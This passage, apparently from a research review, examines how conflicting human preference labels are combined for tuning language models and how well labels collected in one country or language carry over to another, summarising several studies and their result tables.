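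The developer can do better by finding out what makes these raters unusual. If it is schooling, weighting by schooling as well as region will remove much of the error, as long as the pool includes some rural people who left school early. If it doesn't, someone has to recruit them, perhaps through local charities, as Karya did.

### Combining labels that conflict

Raters will disagree even in a perfectly balanced pool, and the developer has to decide how to handle their conflicting labels before training. Ali and colleagues compared five methods, using about three ratings for each of 1,761 replies. Raters differed at least slightly on 85% of the replies. The table shows how much each method reduced toxicity, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with an untuned model.

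| Treatment of the ratings | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings for each reply | 0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Take one rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only replies on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating cut toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Having more ratings to learn from may explain part of the advantage, but it is unlikely to be the main reason. Averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating, even though it leaves only one rating per reply, as majority voting does. If one rater of three finds a reply very toxic, the average still reflects that rating, which a majority vote discards.

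Majority voting was also at a disadvantage here because each reply had only about three raters. On a five-point scale, they must often have all given different answers, and the researchers then broke the tie at random. This would explain why the majority's rating worked hardly better than a single rater's. Majority voting would be much less noisy with 30 raters per reply, so a developer with that many should not expect the same 53%.

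Toxicity is also an unusual case because nearly everyone wants less of it. On many questions of value, one group wants more of what another wants less of. The method of combining labels then determines whose preference the model follows, which matters most for a permanent minority, a group that is outnumbered on question after question. Suppose that 70% of a country's people are devout and 30% are secular, and that they disagree along these lines on ten prompts. If the model follows the majority each time, devout people get the reply they want on all ten prompts and secular people on none. If the 30% on the losing side were different people each time, everyone could get the reply they wanted on seven of the ten. The model would agree with 70% of labels in both cases, so measuring overall agreement would not reveal the problem.

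In a hypothetical example, each group scores three replies to a prompt about grief on a scale from 0 to 100. One reply is spiritual, one is secular, and one offers sympathy and asks whether the user would find talking about faith comforting.

| Reply | Devout (70%) | Secular (30%) | Average | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiritual | 60 | 10 | 45 | 10 |
| Secular | 50 | 80 | 59 | 50 |
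| Asks first | 55 | 60 | 56.5 | 55 |

A majority vote selects the spiritual reply because 70% of people like it best. The vote doesn't account for how little the majority would lose by accepting another reply, or how much the minority dislikes this one. If the developer takes the vote before training, the reward model also gets the same label from a 70–30 split as from a unanimous vote.

Averaging selects the secular reply. It helps a minority only when that minority cares more than the majority. If each group gave its own reply 80 and the other group's reply 20, the spiritual reply would win by 62 to 38, and the minority would lose on every such question. Averaging also assumes that one person's 60 means the same as another's. Kirk and colleagues call choosing the model with the highest average score a form of utilitarianism, and warn that it depends on being able to add up scores from different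 people. Raters who knew the rule could gain influence by giving only zeros and hundreds.

Ordinary preference labels contain no scores, so a developer who keeps them all is averaging votes. The reward model then learns, accurately, that 70% of raters preferred the spiritual reply to the secular one. But tuning with a weak penalty can make the model give the spiritual reply almost every time, so keeping disagreement in the data does not guarantee that the model's replies will reflect it.

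Protecting the worst-off group means choosing the reply whose lowest group score is highest. Here that is the reply that asks first, whose lowest score is 55. This rule gives a permanent minority the most security, because the developer can't offset a very bad result for one group with a good result for a larger one. A related approach, for written principles, is to look for statements that every opinion group supports.

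The rule has drawbacks. A group of 1% can overrule the other 99% if it dislikes a reply strongly enough, even if it does so out of hostility to other people. Scores from small groups are also noisy, so the group that appears worst off may just have the fewest raters. The developer also has to decide which groups to protect. If the list includes urban and rural people but not devout and secular ones, the rule does not protect secular villagers as a group.

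The reply that asks first scores within five points of the devout group's favourite among devout people and 50 points above it among secular people. No method of combining labels could have selected this reply if the developer had generated only the other two.

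## Do preferences collected in one country hold in another?

A developer who cannot afford raters in the country a model is tuned for can reuse preference labels from another country. Whether this works depends on transfer, the degree to which labels from one country improve a model for people in another.

Borrowing every label from another country is the extreme case of a skewed rater pool, because no rater belongs to the target population. The error on each prompt is the whole difference between the two countries. Suppose 70% of people abroad prefer reply A to reply B, which gives a reward gap of 0.85. If 60% of people at home also prefer A, the correct gap is 0.41, so the borrowed labels favour the reply most people at home prefer but overstate its lead. If only 45% of people at home prefer A, the correct gap is −0.20, and the borrowed labels favour the wrong reply. Two countries can therefore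 share labels fairly safely despite small differences on almost every prompt, as long as their majorities agree.

### What did people in five countries choose?

The five-country survey by Zhang and colleagues allows the most direct comparison, because all 15,000 participants chose among the same replies. The 60 prompts were everyday requests, such as help with a wedding toast, a list of productivity tips or a short account of the Normans. Each prompt had four replies, one of which was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers prompted the same model to write the other three, which they selected by hand so that two leaned towards opposite ends of a scale of values and the third was balanced.

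Most of the prompts used one of two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, an international poll. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other goes from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy. A traditional or survival reply scored 0, a balanced reply 0.5, and a secular-rational or self-expression reply 1. Each person's score on a scale was the average score of the replies they chose.

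The distribution of scores was similar in all five countries, clustering around the balanced middle and spreading widely in every direction. Inglehart and Welzel's scales are known for explaining differences between countries, but here they explained differences only within them. Zhang and colleagues suspect the prompts are the reason. The World Values Survey includes questions about God, abortion and national pride, whereas a request for productivity tips gives people little chance to disagree about them.

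Some of the spread within countries is probably chance. Each person judged 20 prompts, about 14 of which used these two scales. The main analysis left out every choice of the default reply, which Americans picked 61% of the time. That left the average American with five or six choices, or about three per scale if the prompts were evenly divided. Someone who picked at random could easily get a lopsided score from three choices. People in each country did choose different replies to the same prompts, but each person made too few choices to show whether they are a traditionalist.

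Leaving out the default reply also removed the clearest difference between the countries. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%, compared with 25% by chance. The default usually leaned towards secular or self-expression values, which Indians may have liked less. They may also have disliked its style, and the translation may have affected the half who read it in Hindi. The survey cannot separate these explanations.

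A rough calculation shows what this difference would mean for borrowed labels. Suppose that in each country the other three replies shared the remaining choices equally. Each would get 13% in the United States and about 22% in India. If choices are proportional to the exponential of the reward, as in the extension of the Bradley-Terry model to several options, the default's lead over each alternative is

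United States: ln(61 / 13) = 1.55

India: ln(35 / 21.7) = 0.48

American labels would correctly show that Indians prefer the default on average, but would make its lead look three times as large as it is. Most Indians could also have preferred something else on particular prompts, which the average would not show.

The survey may make transfer look easier than it is. The researchers did not translate a few prompts they thought would make little sense abroad, such as one about scoring well on the SAT, an American university entrance test. Participants also judged prompts other people had written. A Brazilian asking about their own landlord might have cared more about differences that seemed minor in a stranger's request for travel tips.

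### Why labels from different countries can look alike

Raters in different countries cannot show different preferences if the replies they see are nearly identical. Zhang and colleagues gave the survey's prompts to 21 language models and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to place the models' answers on the same two scales. Almost all the English answers were on the secular and self-expression sides. Only 41% of people scored within the models' range, meaning at or above the lowest model score on both scales.

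The share of people whom the models fail to suit is less certain than that 41% figure suggests. The researchers scored each model on all the relevant prompts but each person on only a few, so chance alone would spread people's scores more widely than the models'. The models' shared lean is harder to attribute to chance, because people's scores centred on the balanced reply and the models' did not.

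This lean affects what a preference dataset can record. When the researchers generated sets of four candidate responses in the usual way, by running a model several times, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional reply, and 30% contained one that reflected survival values. Sampling words more randomly did not reliably help, because different words often expressed the same values.

Suppose 70% of people in one country would choose a spiritual reply to the grieving user over a secular one, but only 30% in another country would. If 15% of the candidate sets offer that choice and raters in both countries respond alike to the rest, the 40-point difference shrinks to 6 points when averaged across the dataset. A developer who compared the two sets of labels might conclude that they were interchangeable.

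The remedy is to have one model write all four replies together and tell it to make them differ. The researchers' instruction began "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" and named no values. The share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival reply rose from 30% to 53%. In the imaginary pair of countries, the visible difference would grow from 6 points to 24. Four sets in ten still had no traditional reply, so a developer interested in a particular disagreement should ask for both sides by name.

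Zhang and colleagues then tested whether more varied candidate replies make values easier to learn. They prepared three sets of replies to prompts from PRISM: replies from several runs of one Llama model, the original replies from 21 models, and replies that one Llama model wrote together so that they would differ. For each set, GPT-4o picked the reply that best expressed a chosen value, such as tradition. The researchers tuned Llama models on these labels and measured how often the tuned model's answers expressed the value more strongly than the original model's.

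The tuned models won about half the time with ordinary candidates, as they would by chance, even when the replies came from 21 models. They won roughly 70–90% of the time with the deliberately varied candidates. The improvement extended to secular and self-expression values, which the models already favoured, because a rater can express a preference for secular replies only when some replies are not secular.

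GPT-4o supplied the labels and judged the results, applying one value consistently. Human raters would disagree with one another, so their labels would produce weaker effects. The experiment shows that similar candidate responses can prevent a model from learning a preference, whichever country the raters come from, but it did not measure how strongly people in any country hold that preference.

### How well does a general reward model predict local choices?

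*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing transfer with real people's labels. The researchers used PRISM's English conversations from seven countries and converted participants' scores into pairs of preferred and rejected replies. They measured how often a general reward model, trained on broad preference data, predicted the local choice. Then, for each country, they tuned the model on local labels and tested it on about 15% of the country's participants, whose labels they had kept out of training.

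They ran the test with a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project and a larger one from Tülu 3. The table shows the percentage of choices that each model predicted correctly. Guessing would get 50%.

| Country | Small model, general | Small model, tuned locally | Larger model, general | Larger model, tuned locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 54.5 | 60.0 | 63.6 | 63.6 |
| South Africa | 64.1 | 61.8 | 63.4 | 61.5 |
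| New Zealand | 56.6 | 62.6 | 61.6 | 65.7 |
| Australia | 59.6 | 59.9 | 66.2 | 65.0 |
| Mexico | 51.6 | 60.9 | 51.6 | 52.2 |
| Israel | 63.0 | 66.0 | 62.7 | 62.5 |
| Canada | 60.4 | 63.6 | 68.8 | 69.6 |
| Average | 58.6 | 62.1 | 62.6 | 62.9 |

Local labels raised the small model's average from 58.6% to 62.1%. Mexico gained more than nine points, while South Africa lost about two. With the larger model, the average gain was only 0.3 points and Mexico's gain almost disappeared. The larger model also predicted local choices slightly better without local labels than the small one did with them. On this evidence, a developer with a weak reward model might gain as much from replacing it with a larger one as from collecting new labels.

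People in the same country also disagree, so differences between countries cannot explain the whole gap between 58.6% and 100%. OpenAI's early contractors, for example, agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. Oh and colleagues left out the United States and Britain, which they treated as the majority view, so there is no score from either country to compare with the others. Accuracy also did not fall with cultural distance from those two countries. The small general model did better in South Africa and Israel than in Canada, Australia or New Zealand.

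The results for individual countries are also fragile. A country needed only slightly more than 20 participants to qualify, and a 15% test group drawn from 30 people has only four or five members. A few Mexicans with unusual tastes could therefore account for much of Mexico's gain. The researchers trained each model three times with the data in a different order, which measures chance variation in training but not in who was in the test group.

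A further experiment shows why a developer shouldn't assume that disagreement reflects culture. Oh and colleagues trained the small model only on pairs where the local rater had disagreed with the general model, reasoning that these pairs would capture what is distinctive about a country. Its accuracy fell to 46.9%, worse than guessing, because it had learned to contradict the general model even on the many pairs where local people agreed with it. Some of the disagreements also had nothing to do with nationality. One of the most extreme involved an answer about slicing a cheesecake that trailed off into computer code.

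Their own method kept much of this selection but gave a label less weight the more strongly it contradicted the general model. With adjusted settings, it averaged 63.4% on the small model. Starting from foreign labels and partly discounting local disagreements seems to have worked better than relying on the disagreements alone. But the method also discounts strong preferences that a country really does hold against the general view.

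### Would another country's labels have worked as well?

A gain from Mexican labels shows that Mexican preferences are distinctive only if labels from other countries help less. Oh and colleagues did not report this comparison. All their labels came from PRISM, in which models were told to answer in no more than 50 words and many conversations dealt with controversial subjects. Labels from any country could teach a reward model trained on other material to judge such answers better, so Canadian labels could also help it predict Mexican participants' preferences. The researchers could check this by testing each of the seven tuned models on participants from the other six countries, which would require no new labels.

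*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) gives enough figures to estimate how such a swap might turn out for tuned language models. The researchers used AI models to turn people's answers to a values survey into preference pairs, and tuned a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B for each of India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. An AI judge then scored each copy from 1 to 7 on nine cultural traits, such as assertiveness and attitudes to hierarchy. They compared these scores with results from GLOBE, a survey of managers in 62 societies, and took the average distance across the nine traits as the model's error. For India, tuning cut the error from 1.30 to 0.94.

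The five real country profiles were 0.49 points apart on average, but the five tuned models were only 0.09 apart. Tuning had preserved about 18% of the difference between countries. Because the error is a distance, swapping models has a limited effect:

change in a country's error ≤ distance between its own model and the borrowed one

If India's model differed from the others by about the average amount, using another country's model for India would add at most 0.09 to the error. Tuning had reduced the error by 0.36, so at least three quarters of the improvement would remain. The tuned models would therefore be nearly interchangeable, but mainly because tuning had moved them all in a similar direction and missed most of the differences between the countries.

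The tuning method seems partly responsible. When Agarwal and colleagues trained the models to imitate the preferred answers instead of direct preference optimization, the models kept up to 30% of the difference between countries. A model can also improve its score for a country by moving towards a worldwide average. The researchers recognised this risk and ran extra tests on Brazil because its profile is further from the average than India's. They do not report testing one country's model on another country.

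People did notice some improvement. The researchers showed Indian, Brazilian and Japanese participants pairs of answers, one from the original model and one from the model tuned for their country, and asked which was more typical of their country's values. The estimated probability of choosing the tuned model's answer was 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though Brazil's figure was not clearly different from 50%. The researchers did not show Indians answers from the model tuned for Japan, so the Indian participants may have been responding to something that all the tuned models shared.

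Labels from the target country do not guarantee a better fit. Agarwal and colleagues tuned the same Llama model on labels from Meta's Community Alignment dataset, using Indian raters for India and Brazilian raters for Brazil. The Indian labels produced moderate gains on the cultural traits and the Brazilian labels produced none, although both sets were larger than the researchers' own. This may reflect the measure more than the labels, because Community Alignment's raters chose replies they personally liked, and a Brazilian can like a reply that does not resemble the average outlook of Brazilian managers.

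Earlier research looked for national effects in models whose developers were not aiming at any one country. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) cites Ryan and colleagues (2024) for the finding that tuning after the first stage of training can introduce unintended shifts. The models of that time are now several generations old, so developers cannot use the result to estimate how far a current model would shift.

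### Do model rankings and ratings of offence change by region?

Developers also use preference data to choose between finished models, so a ranking from one region may mislead buyers in another. Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking of PRISM's 21 models changed somewhat with participants' region. A government that chose the overall favourite could get a model that its own residents would have ranked lower.

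These regional rankings are weak evidence about individual countries. Agarwal and colleagues report that PRISM included nine people from India, nine from Japan, and one each from Brazil and Malaysia, and they judged the dataset too sparse to tune models for those countries. As with PRISM's age groups, a region's ranking may also reflect the topics its participants raised rather than their taste in answers. Separating the two would require people in each region to judge the same replies to the same prompts.

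In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) used shared material, but it was social media comments rather than chatbot replies. They recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, all with good English, and grouped the countries into eight regions. Each person rated 40 comments, five of which were quality checks, on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive".

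Average ratings differed significantly between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. The differences remained when the researchers accounted for age, gender or social status, and also when they gave participants a definition of extremely offensive language. But the differences were fairly small. The average was 1.19 in Arab countries and 0.80 in Oceania, while ratings within each region typically varied by more than a point. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions.

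A large study can detect small differences, so "25 of 28" and "2.9%" are compatible. Knowing a user's country does little to help a developer predict how that user will react. But a small shift in the average may still matter to a developer who must set one threshold for millions of people, because it changes how many of them find a given reply offensive.

People who cared more than others in their country about avoiding harm, or about bodily and spiritual purity, tended to rate comments as more offensive. Once the researchers accounted for these personal differences, a country's average concern with harm or purity had no significant effect on the ratings. Recruiting raters from many countries without checking that their moral outlooks vary could therefore miss much of the disagreement.

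Differences in ratings may also exaggerate differences in preference labels. Suppose an Egyptian rates two comments 3 and 2 for offensiveness, and a New Zealander rates them 2 and 1. Their ratings differ, but both would choose the second comment as less offensive, so their preference labels would match. A comparison removes any general tendency to give high or low ratings. The difference would matter if a developer used the ratings to decide when a model should refuse. If the model blocked comments rated 2 or higher, it would block both in Egypt but only the first in New Zealand.

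### How does transfer depend on the prompt?

The case for using labels from another country is strongest for everyday requests that are much the same everywhere, such as summarising a text or preparing for a speech. In the five-country survey, people's choices among the available values were distributed similarly across countries, and a good general reward model did about as well without local labels as with them in most of the seven PRISM countries. Even for these requests, preferences about tone may not carry over, because Llama's default answer was not equally popular across countries. Labels from Americans could lead a model to overestimate how likely Indians are to like the style Americans like.

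Applying one country's preferences in another is riskier for contested questions of value. Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on survey answers from 500 people in India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe to guess each person's country. It was right 89% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The survey questions included what children should learn and whether men have more right to jobs than women.

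That result is compatible with the finding that country explains little about individual ratings, because many small differences can add up. Suppose two countries each split 60–40 on 41 independent questions, always in opposite directions. Guessing a person's country from one answer would be right only 60% of the time, but choosing the country that most of their 41 answers point to would be right about 90% of the time. Each country still has a 40% minority on every question, but labels borrowed from the other country would favour that minority's answer on all 41.

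Dao-Sy and colleagues describe the Moral Machine experiment, which collected 40 million decisions about whom a car should spare in a crash. People in different countries differed in how strongly they favoured the young over the old, or the many over the few. A difference in strength does not always change the majority's choice, so labels might transfer between countries for one dilemma but not for another on which opinion is more evenly split. *CRISP* (2026), which trains a reward model for behaviour in particular cultural settings, cites growing evidence that a model can rate replies well in general but still predict culturally dependent preferences poorly.

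Preference labels for answers about local law, services and customs should not transfer between countries, except by luck. A rater in Lyon who compares two answers about Brazilian bereavement leave can judge which is clearer, but has no reason to know which is correct. Researchers have little reason to include such prompts in an international comparison, which is why the five-country survey dropped some of them. A developer whose model mostly answers questions about local services would therefore be applying the survey's results to the kind of prompt it left out.

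There seems to be no published experiment in which people from several countries judged both a model tuned on their compatriots' labels and one tuned on another country's, with the same prompts and varied candidate replies. Condolences, family disputes and religious advice would be good subjects for such an experiment, because they mix ordinary helpfulness with values and local custom. Most existing labels are also in English or rest on translated prompts, so it is unclear how far preferences carry over between languages.

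A developer can test labels from another country before relying on them. If 400 randomly chosen residents compare the same pair of replies that foreign raters judged, the margin of error is about five percentage points. That is enough to distinguish a country where 70% prefer the spiritual reply from one where 45% do, but not to distinguish 52% from 48%. Repeating this for a few dozen prompts of each type would show where the majorities differ, and would cost much less than relabelling the whole dataset.

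## Do preferences collected in one language carry over to another?

Using preference labels from another language is different from using labels from another country. Labels collected in Lisbon are in the right language for a Brazilian model but come from the wrong country. English labels collected in Nairobi come from the right country for a Kenyan model, but many of its users will write in Swahili.

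Spanish, Arabic and English are each spoken in many countries, and a single country can have many languages. India's constitution lists 22, and Kenya has dozens besides English and Swahili, its official languages. People who share a language can still judge the same text differently. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) found that raters from closely related countries agreed about English posts more than randomly formed groups of raters did, while raters from culturally distant countries agreed less. Labels from Singapore tended to differ most from the rest.

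A developer can treat each national variety of a language separately. Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) did this for 47 varieties in *MENLO*, which separates European from South American Portuguese. They wrote prompt templates in English with blanks for details such as the country and the holiday. Native speakers translated the templates and filled in the blanks, and raters from each variety's region judged the replies. The raters agreed closely (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84), partly because they followed detailed scoring guides.

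### What does translation do to a label?

A native label comes from a native speaker who read the replies in the target language. A translated label starts as a judgement about two replies in another language, usually English. The developer then translates the prompt and both replies and keeps the original judgement. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) used an OpenAI model to translate 3,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, an English dataset, into each target language and kept the rankings unchanged.

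Translation preserves a preference based on content. If annotators preferred one reply because it got a sum right or followed the instructions, it should still be the better reply in Korean.

Preferences about style are less likely to carry over. When one system translates both replies, they tend to be equally stilted, so a model can't learn to write naturally from comparing them. Translation can also change the tone. German, unlike English, has familiar and polite forms of "you". An English-speaking rater may have chosen a condolence message for its warmth, but a translation that addresses a widowed stranger with the familiar form could sound presumptuous, even though the label would still mark it as the better reply.

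*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) gives a small example of such an error. A lead rater used English translations to mark phrases in which a chatbot praised or contradicted its user, and two native speakers of each language then checked the marks against the original text. Both German speakers rejected some of the marks for praise. "Vivid" and "practical" had looked like compliments in English, but the German originals, "bildhafte" and "praxisnah", did not. A rater choosing the less flattering of two translated replies could make the same mistake, although the task in this study was not preference comparison.

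Translated datasets also keep the topics the original users asked about. American prompts translated into Japanese are unlikely to include a question about how much money to give at a Japanese funeral.

A developer could avoid translation by having bilingual people judge English replies. Working in English might change their moral judgements, since *Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) reported that people using a foreign language were substantially more willing to sacrifice one person to save five. But a later meta-analysis, described in the review *Beyond Trolleyology*, found this effect only in dilemmas involving direct contact with the victim, and even there it was very small. Studies of people who learned both languages early disagree. *Moral Judgement in Early Bilinguals* (Wong and Ng, 2018) found some effect among 86 English–Chinese bilinguals, while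 *Meanness trumps language* (Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues, 2023) found none among 52 Catalan–Spanish students. The bigger problems are probably that this approach excludes everyone who reads no English and never shows raters how the model writes in their own language.

Native speakers' labels can be less useful when the responses they compare are poor. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that an AI judge consistently rated models' answers lower in Hindi and Swahili than in English. English answers translated into Hindi scored better than Hindi answers translated into English, which suggests the judge was not just penalizing Hindi. Hindi-speaking raters might therefore teach a model more if they compared a reply translated from English with one the model generated directly in Hindi.

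### General helpfulness in 23 languages

Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, built their preference data from pairs of this kind. The researchers, most of them at the research lab of the AI company Cohere, translated about 50,000 English prompts into 22 other languages. One Cohere model answered each prompt in English, and a translation system translated the answer. A second Cohere model, trained for many languages, answered directly in the target language. A Cohere reward model, rather than people, supplied the preference labels. It ranked the translated answer lower 91% of the time, either because translation had made it worse or because the second model was better.

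The researchers used these labels to tune Aya 23 8B, an open model that covers 23 languages. They then tested it on languages absent from the preference data to see whether labels in a few languages would improve the model in others. The table shows how often an AI judge, GPT-4-Turbo, preferred the tuned model's answer and how often it preferred the original's. The remaining comparisons were ties.

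| Preference data | Method | Tuned model preferred | Original preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | Direct preference optimization | 42.9% | 40.9% |
| English only | Reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 39.3% |
| Five languages | Direct preference optimization | 43.3% | 39.5% |
| Five languages | Reinforcement learning | 54.9% | 35.5% |

All four versions used 50,000 prompts, so the five-language data did better because of its variety. Reinforcement learning may have done better because the model kept writing new answers for the reward model to score, whereas direct preference optimization used a fixed set of pairs.

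These gains are weak evidence of what native raters would prefer. The reward model that supplied the labels agreed with GPT-4-Turbo on 87% of comparisons across the 23 languages, so a model tuned to satisfy one was likely to satisfy the other. The test's compilers also chose its 200 instructions to avoid cultural and geographic references. The experiment showed that an AI model's preferences about general answers carry over between languages, but it didn't test whether Turkish or Vietnamese speakers share those preferences.

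Other studies make it plausible that speakers of different languages share many preferences. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) found that in summarisation and conversation tasks, a reward model trained on another language sometimes tuned a model better than one trained on the target language, and human judges agreed. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), an AI judge agreed with native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese on which answer was more helpful in 88–93% of comparisons where neither called a tie. There was only one volunteer per language, but agreement was no lower in Korean or Chinese than in English.

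*Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models trained on 86,000 English comparisons against models trained on machine translations of the same comparisons into Spanish, Italian, Korean or Chinese. On average, the English-trained models were more accurate in all four languages, by 2.6 to 6 percentage points. This does not show that English labels are better than local ones, because the experiment included no labels originally collected in those languages.

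The averages also combine opposite results in Chinese. English training raised accuracy on reasoning questions, which include mathematics and computer code, by 17 to 27 points, but lowered it on ordinary chat by 11 to 14 points. Wording matters much more to the quality of a conversational reply than to the correctness of a sum, which is the same in any language.

Transfer is also weaker for languages with little text online. *M-RewardBench* (2024) tested reward models on translated comparisons in 23 languages and found that they performed differently in English than in other languages, and better in languages with more data. Newer reward models beat those early results, according to *CroCo* (2026), but the gap has not closed everywhere. *Relic* (2025) found that reward models trained on widely used languages were often unreliable in Indian languages with little data. *mR3* (2025) reports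 that models trained only on English comparisons led on an English test but lagged on multilingual ones, including *IndoPref* (2025), for which native Indonesian speakers supplied the labels and wrote many of the prompts.

*GRPO Beyond English* (2026) found a similar pattern in training on reasoning problems, which does not use preference labels. Much of the improvement from training in one language carried over to others, and for two models Bengali was the best source for Chinese. Swahili and Telugu gained less from other languages and more from their own data. Both findings matter for Kenya and India, where a developer is likely to be short of labels in languages like these.

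### Local knowledge in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese

In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) tested whether preference labels from native speakers could improve models' answers to questions about local culture. They assembled 3,490 questions in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese. Some came from existing datasets, but these contained little about everyday customs, which local people rarely write down. Native speakers who had lived abroad therefore wrote new questions based on social media posts about culture shock.

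Nine people (two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese) supplied most of the labels. They ranked answers from nine models and scored each answer from 1 to 10 for cultural appropriateness. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question became a preference pair. The researchers then tuned four open models on these pairs with direct preference optimization. GPT-4o scored the tuned models' answers to 150 new questions per culture by comparing them with answers written by people. Its scores had a correlation of 0.93 with native raters' scores.

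| Model | Chinese, before → after | Arab, before → after | Japanese, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.90 | 5.33 → 5.85 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.29 → 7.61 | 4.62 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.89 | 3.30 → 3.87 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.39 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

The native labels beat every general preference dataset the researchers tried in 10 of these 12 cases. Guo and colleagues stress that the general datasets were 3 to 17 times larger, which is true only for Arabic and Japanese. In Japanese, there were 757 questions with native labels and about 12,900 general pairs. In Chinese, the larger general sets had 1,700 and 2,000 pairs, compared with 1,513 questions with native labels.

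All of these larger sets were machine translations from English, and their labels were either chosen by GPT-4 or assigned on the assumption that its answers were always better. They differed from the native set in subject, in language and in who supplied the labels, so their poor results can't show which difference mattered.

HelpSteer3 is a better comparison because people labelled text originally written in Chinese. Three of the four models got worse at questions about Chinese culture after tuning on its Chinese pairs, about 1,100 of them on general subjects. Evidently, human labels in the right language were not enough, and the questions in the pairs also had to be about the culture.

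Results depended on what a model had already learned. Tuning lowered Mistral 7B's score on questions about things specific to Chinese culture from 3.03 to 2.43. Guo and colleagues conclude that a model needs some basic cultural knowledge before preference tuning can help. Preference tuning may bring out facts the model learned earlier, but it is an inefficient way to teach new ones. But a low starting score doesn't always mean the knowledge is missing. Llama began almost as low as Mistral in Chinese and gained more than any other model.

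Training on more text in the local language helped weak models far more than labels did. Llama's Japanese score rose from 2.63 to 3.11 with native labels alone. Swallow, a version of Llama trained further on Japanese text, scored 5.69 without the labels and 6.01 with them, enough to beat an ordinary Llama model with 70 billion parameters. A developer whose model knows little about a country should probably spend money on local text before buying many labels.

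The researchers also varied which cultures the questions were about. In each run, they tuned Llama on the same number of pairs, which were all about the local culture, all about foreign cultures, or half of each. Training only on pairs about foreign cultures lowered its scores on local questions, but the mixture gave the highest scores. Perhaps the contrast helped the model tell local customs from foreign ones. The paper reports increases from 4.69 to 4.87 in Chinese and from 2.98 to 3.50 in Arabic, but one passage attributes them to mixing and another to local pairs, so it is unclear how much mixing helped. The foreign questions were also in Chinese or Arabic, and native speakers of those languages judged the answers. The result therefore supports asking Chinese raters about German customs, but it is not evidence for using German raters' labels to tune a Chinese model.

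Native speakers don't know everything about their culture either. Without looking anything up, Chinese speakers could answer all the questions about everyday life but only half of those about specific cultural items. Japanese speakers could answer only 17% of the questions about specific items. Questions of this kind, such as one about a minor poet, may therefore need a specialist.

Guo and colleagues left out highly controversial topics, such as whether security concerns about the niqab are justified. They preferred questions with a broadly shared answer, such as whether Chinese people like stinky tofu, where the shared answer is that some do and many don't. This choice helps explain why their raters agreed so closely, with alphas of 0.84 to 0.92. Two Arab raters could therefore judge these questions reasonably well, but not questions as controversial as the one about the niqab.

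### Harm that outsiders may miss

*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian et al., 2024) separates harms that people recognise everywhere from harms that depend on local context. Paid native speakers of eight languages wrote harmful prompts and marked each one as global or local. A request for help with suicide is a global harm, while a question in Filipino about why the Badjao should not be educated is a local one. The question is offensive in any country, but only someone who knows that the Badjao are an indigenous group whom the Philippine education system has left out will understand how offensive it is. The share of local prompts was 34% across all 7,419 prompts, and ranged from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino.

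The researchers took 100 of the prompts in each language, had an AI model generate variations, and collected two models' answers to each. GPT-4, rather than native speakers, then chose the better answer. The researchers tuned Aya 23 8B on these labels and a larger amount of general preference data, in six of the languages. The table shows how far the share of harmful answers fell, also as judged by GPT-4.

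| Harmful prompts in training | Fall in local harm | Fall in global harm |
|---|---|---|
| Global only | 59.3% | 66.2% |
| Local only | 71.1% | 77.8% |
| Both | 59.7% | 64.3% |

Training on one kind of harm clearly reduced the other, which makes sense if the model was mostly learning to recognise hostility and decline to respond. More surprisingly, local prompts worked best even against global harms. This advantage was much smaller when the model learned only by imitating preferred answers. Mixing in global prompts removed it in that case, so a developer should not count on it.

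GPT-4 also missed much of the harm. Native speakers who checked a sample of answers from the model trained on both kinds of prompt rated 30.5% harmful, compared with GPT-4's 14.4%. They too found a large improvement, from 56.7% before tuning. But if GPT-4 overlooks an insult when judging a finished model, it can also overlook it when supplying preference labels, and the model may then learn to prefer the insulting answer.

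### Values

A reward model can judge general helpfulness well in a language and still judge cultural questions poorly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, showed this with CARB, a test in ten languages in which a reward model must pick the one suitable answer out of four. They used 17 reward models to tune copies of a Llama model and measured how well each copy handled cultural questions. The reward models' CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the results, while their scores on M-RewardBench, which consists of translated general comparisons, explained less than 10%.

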